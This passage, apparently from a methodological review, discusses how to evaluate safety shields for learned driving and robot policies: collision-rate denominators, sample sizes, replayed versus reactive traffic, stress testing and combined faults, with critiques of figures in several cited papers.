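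With the same shield in place, choosing actions at random led to more collisions than using the ordinary policy. The shield must therefore let some dangerous movements through, and a better policy proposes fewer of them.

These results come from a robotics company's preprint, and some of its other figures look wrong. For example, the collision predictor's alarm threshold is meant to catch 90% of collisions, so random guessing should miss about 10% of them, but its reported miss rate is 88%.

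Keeping the scenarios identical can be hard, as in Goodall (2026), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. The method learns a probabilistic model of how a system moves and lets the learned policy act only if a backup controller could probably still return the system to a safe region. Two of the rival methods, Bastani's and its later extension, need an exact model, so Goodall removed the noise and disturbances when testing them and acknowledges that this made their task easier.

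### Testing a policy without its shield

A policy that trained with a shield may depend on it, as the lane-keeping experiment in TORCS suggested. To measure this, researchers need policies trained with and without the shield, and they need to test each policy both ways. With invented numbers, the collisions per 1,000 trips might be:

| Training | Shield off in the test | Shield on in the test |
|---|---|---|
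| Without shield | 40 | 10 |
| With shield | 120 | 5 |

If a study reports only the drop from 40 collisions to 5, readers will conclude that the shield prevents seven in eight collisions, but they won't learn that the policy trained with the shield is three times as dangerous on its own as the policy trained without it. If the shield stops working on more than about 6% of trips, the policy trained with it causes more collisions overall than the other policy.

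Tomashevskiy tested only a policy that had been trained without the shield. The shield reduced the policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% across four simulated driving tasks and four levels of change in traffic. This is good evidence of the shield's effect at run time, but it does not show how a policy trained with the shield would drive.

Goodall tested the policy without the shield after each training update. At the end of training, the shielded system had no violations, but the policy alone was still unsafe. The policy had also practised without the shield inside the learned model, where it received no further reward after a violation. Letting a policy experience its own mistakes is therefore not always enough to make it safe without a shield.

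Goodall's table reports safety at the end of training, but violations occurred earlier, while the learned model was still inaccurate. An evaluation of a car that learns on the road would need to count those earlier violations.

### Rates need a denominator

A collision rate can be measured per episode, per kilometre or per decision. Suppose a car averages 12.6 m/s over a 100 s episode, covering 1.26 km, making 100 high-level choices and taking 1,000 control steps. If it crashes once in 100 such episodes, its collision rate is 1% per episode, about 8 per 1,000 km, 0.01% per high-level choice or 0.001% per control step.

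Jin and colleagues do not say what their collision rates are percentages of, and as noted earlier, the rates are too low to be shares of 100 test episodes. An earlier paper from the same group, *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025), also gives the collision rate as a percentage without saying of what.

The percentages may be collisions divided by seconds of driving. The test lasted up to 10,000 s, so 0.07% would mean about seven collisions without the mechanism, and 0.03% about three with it. This is a guess, but it gives whole numbers for every method in the simulator test. Dividing by control steps fits less well, because the worst method's 0.33% would then mean about 330 collisions in 100 episodes. If the guess is right, the drop from seven to three could easily be chance.

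The choice of denominator can change the size of a reported improvement, even when the denominator is clearly stated. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a safeguard based on worst-case prediction with one that learns when the driving policy can avoid a collision by itself.

| Measure | Worst-case safeguard | Adaptive safeguard | Reduction |
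|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the test | 66 | 43 | 35% |
| Collisions per 1,000 km of the test | 8.2 | 6.0 | 27% |
| Estimated collisions per million km of ordinary driving | 4.1 | 2.4 | 41% |

The 35% reduction is in the number of collisions, although the paper describes it as a reduction in the collision rate. The distance driven was apparently shorter with the adaptive safeguard, so the rate per kilometre fell by less than 35%. The last row is the most relevant to a driver, but it depends on how well the study estimated the frequency of dangerous situations in ordinary traffic.

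Some collision rates count near-collisions instead of actual collisions. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) added one to its count whenever the car headed toward an obstacle and came within half a metre of it. The program then stopped the car and put it back on its route. One conventional planner had between 1.1 and 1.9 of these events per 100 m in three parking lots, equivalent to more than 10,000 per 1,000 km.

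Near misses are still worth counting because they are more common than crashes, so a comparison based on them needs fewer trips. But a safety layer can change how near misses relate to crashes. In Tomashevskiy's experiments, the shield often reduced both collisions and the minimum distance to other vehicles. Tomashevskiy's explanation is that the shield allows small gaps and intervenes only when they become dangerous.

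That is plausible, but the published distances are unreliable. For merging without the shield, three of the four minimum distances (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41) have the same digits as the collision rates (0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254). This looks like a copying error, which might also explain the puzzling fall in the collision rate to 2.5% under the strongest change in traffic, if the true rate was 25.4%.

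Evaluations should count hard braking separately, with a stated threshold such as 4 m/s², because it endangers cars behind. In the 2020 comparison, the worst-case safeguard led to 95.5 hard-braking events per 1,000 km, while the adaptive one led to 3.9 because it changed lanes more often. The two differed much less in collisions. Li and colleagues saw H-CtRL brake very hard when a car ahead slowed down and blamed controllers that ignored comfort, but did not count how often this happened.

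The comparison should also report route completion separately from safety, because a single score that combines them doesn't show which one an engineer has to fix. The CARLA simulator's driving score, for example, multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. A car that drives 60% of its route perfectly and then stops permanently can score the same as one that finishes the route with an infraction factor of 0.6.

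### Safety with the learned policy switched out

A low collision rate is weak evidence of a good learned policy if that policy rarely drives. Goodall's hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The shielded system scored 100% for safety over 1,000-step episodes because the shield intervened at every step. Its return was exactly 1,000, the full bonus for staying upright, so the robot apparently earned nothing for moving forward.

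In effect, this was a test of the backup controller alone. The intervention rate makes the result obvious, and running that controller by itself would have done so too. Goodall attributes the problem to the small region in which the backup controller could guarantee safety. The same could happen to a car whose fallback controller can handle only light traffic.

Zhong and colleagues propose reporting the frequency of each fallback step alongside the collision rate. Their robot first stops, then backs up to an earlier position, then looks for new movements, and finally asks for human help. For a car, separate frequencies would distinguish brief slowdowns from stops that need a remote operator.

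The intervention rate also needs a denominator. If a layer brakes once for two seconds on every 100-second trip, it intervenes on 100% of trips but for only 2% of the time. Researchers should report both figures, as Guan and Li did for their nuPlan tests. A high rate may be appropriate, since a poor policy in dangerous traffic needs many corrections. The 2020 study is encouraging because interventions fell from 96.3 to 51.0 per 1,000 km and collisions also fell.

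Tomashevskiy's theory also shows why the rate matters. If the shield intervenes with a probability of at most η at each step, and each replacement changes that step's reward by at most Δ, then the change in expected discounted return is at most

$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With η = 5%, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 5. The paper does not report a measured intervention rate or a completion rate, so readers cannot calculate the limit for its experiments. The proof's reward comparison also assumes that the two cars differ only on the steps where the shield acts, but in traffic one early braking manoeuvre can change every gap the car meets afterwards.

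### How many trips are enough

A test with no crashes still leaves room for a crash rate above zero. If the true rate is p per episode, the probability of n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a system that completes 100 episodes without a crash could still have a true crash rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% takes about 10,000 crash-free episodes, and showing that there is fewer than one crash per million kilometres takes about three million crash-free kilometres.

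When crashes occur, an interval gives the range of crash rates consistent with the result. H-CtRL collided in 10 of 100 episodes at the intersection (95% interval roughly 5 to 18%), and its slow controller collided in 7 of 100 (roughly 3 to 14%). The intervals overlap widely, so the test cannot show which of the two is safer. If the true rates were 10% and 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 episodes of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The completion rates, 85% and 24%, are far enough apart that 100 episodes of each are enough to show a difference.

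Larger counts can also be less conclusive than they look. The 2020 safeguard study compared 66 collisions with 43, but the adaptive safeguard's collision rate per kilometre could be anywhere from half the other's rate to slightly above it.

Running both systems on the same scenarios lets researchers compare the outcomes one by one. Suppose the learned policy crashes in 10 of 100 scenarios and the combined system in 4. If these were separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. But if the combined system prevented six of the original crashes and caused no new ones, the probability that all six changes would go the same way by chance is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Reporting improved and worsened scenarios separately also reveals new failures, such as the 13 safe nuPlan scenarios that RPE made unsafe.

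The runs with the combined system and with the learned policy alone contain the same traffic only if the random numbers for the other drivers don't depend on what the ego vehicle does. Otherwise, a single correction by the safety layer can give every later car a different speed.

Training is another source of random variation. Five training runs of the same method can produce one dangerous policy and four good ones, so testing each policy for 100 episodes yields 500 episodes but covers only five independently trained systems. Researchers who want to recommend the method, rather than one trained policy, have to report how much the results vary between training runs.

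### Replayed and reactive traffic

In *open-loop replay*, the simplest use of recorded traffic, a planner proposes a path for each recorded moment, but the ego vehicle follows its recorded route regardless. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway construction zones, points out that this fixes the car's progress in advance. A safety layer that would have stopped the car permanently can therefore look as good as one that would have let it continue.

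In *closed-loop* tests, the ego vehicle moves as its controller commands. The other cars may still follow their recordings, as in the H-CtRL tests, and this can make a cautious safety layer score worse. If the ego vehicle slows from 15 to 10 m/s with a recorded car 20 m behind it, and that car stays at 15 m/s, they collide about four seconds later.

Reactive traffic removes these artificial crashes, but if the simulated drivers always brake for the ego vehicle, a reckless learned policy looks safe and the safety layer seems unnecessary. *nuPlan-R* tested a range of planners with both its learned drivers and nuPlan's original reactive cars, which follow a hand-written formula. Its results suggest that the learned traffic is a better test of how planners interact with others, but a learned driver can still misrepresent behaviour that is rare in its training data.

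*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that the choice between replayed and reactive traffic also matters in training. It trained a model of the ego vehicle with each type, and with an equal mix, and counted collisions over six seconds. In the first second, fully reactive training did over 23% better than replay. Over the full six seconds, its advantage shrank when the model replanned every half second, and the mix gave the most robust results. Because these results concern training a predictor, they do not establish which traffic gives the fairest test of a safety layer.

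Researchers should test in both replayed and reactive traffic and classify the collisions. If the layer's benefit disappears in reactive traffic, or if most of the remaining collisions in replay are hits from behind, they should look at individual cases before drawing a conclusion.

### Searching for rare crashes

Waiting for rare crashes takes too long, so researchers also search for them. *Adaptive stress testing* trains an opponent that controls other road users or sensor errors. The opponent receives a reward for causing a failure, and the reward is higher when the events that caused it are more likely. For example, a crash caused by one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 brings a higher reward than a crash that requires three independent events of 1 in 100 each, which have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

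Such a search finds failures but does not give their frequency on the road. For that, the test has to correct for having made dangerous behaviour more common:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\, \frac{P_{\text{road}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{test}}(x_i)}$$

C is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the probability of traffic behaviour x on the road divided by its probability in the test. If a sharp cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000 but on half of the test trips, each crash after a cut-in counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 1,000 test trips produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is four crashes per million real trips.

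An error in the assumed frequency of cut-ins changes this estimate proportionally. The error matters less when researchers compare two controllers, because it affects both.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to create dangerous encounters and used this kind of correction. They left the long stretches in which nothing dangerous could happen out of the training. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

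*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) presents a more recent search method, which tries sequences of moves in the traffic simulator SUMO and explores the promising ones further. It found collisions in 85% of 2,000 runs, with an average of about 428 different collision trajectories per run. Without its requirements for feasible and natural behaviour, it found collisions in 75.6% of runs.

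With the requirements, the search relied mainly on hard braking to cause crashes. Without them, it more often made cars accelerate toward others, which real drivers seldom do. The 85% is the success rate of the search and does not measure how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic.

Researchers comparing a learned policy with the combined system should run a separate search for crashes on each, and both searches should be equally long. A search run only on the learned policy will find crashes that the safety layer can prevent, but not the new ones that the layer causes, such as when it stops the car in the middle of a junction. Researchers also need to check whether any sequence of actions could have avoided each crash, because a safety layer can't prevent an unavoidable one.

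### Breaking the layer's own assumptions

A safety layer usually performs well when the simulator matches the layer's model. Goodall's tests include sensor noise and disturbances, but the method takes the size of the noise and the limits of the disturbances as known. Exceeding those limits would be a harder test. Tomashevskiy varied traffic density and behaviour, but not the sensors, computing delay or road grip.

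Tests should also include faults that occur together. For example, a car may be travelling at 20 m/s toward a stationary truck. The safety layer calculates a stopping distance of 25 m from an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s². It starts to brake when the measured gap is 35 m, which leaves a margin of 10 m.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| None | stops 10 m short |
| Slippery road limits braking to 6 m/s² | stops 1.7 m short |
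| Brakes respond 0.3 s late | stops 4 m short |
| True gap is 3 m shorter than measured | stops 7 m short |
| Late brakes and shorter gap | stops 1 m short |
| Slippery road and shorter gap | hits the truck at 4 m/s |
| Slippery road and late brakes | hits the truck at 7 m/s |
| All three | hits the truck at 9 m/s |

The layer passes every single-fault test but fails three of the four tests that combine faults. A thorough test would increase each fault in steps, alone and in combination, until collisions begin.

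Delay needs particular care because an average doesn't show the slowest decisions. On the robot's own computer, the full decision in Zhong and colleagues' system took 590 ms at the median and 870 ms at the 99th percentile. A car at 20 m/s travels 12 m in the first time and 17 m in the second. Moving the ranking to a nearby computer cut the median to 165 ms, but 0.4% of decisions missed a 300 ms deadline, which would be one every 25 s at ten decisions a second. The shield takes 14 ms and runs on the robot, so it can still act when the ranking is late.

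The learned policy alone has to be tested under the same faults as the combined system, because a safety layer acting on bad information can cause crashes that the policy would not have caused. Suppose the layer prevents 60 crashes per million kilometres, but one in ten of its reactions to false detections ends in a rear-end collision. It then causes more crashes than it prevents once false detections exceed 0.6 per 1,000 km.
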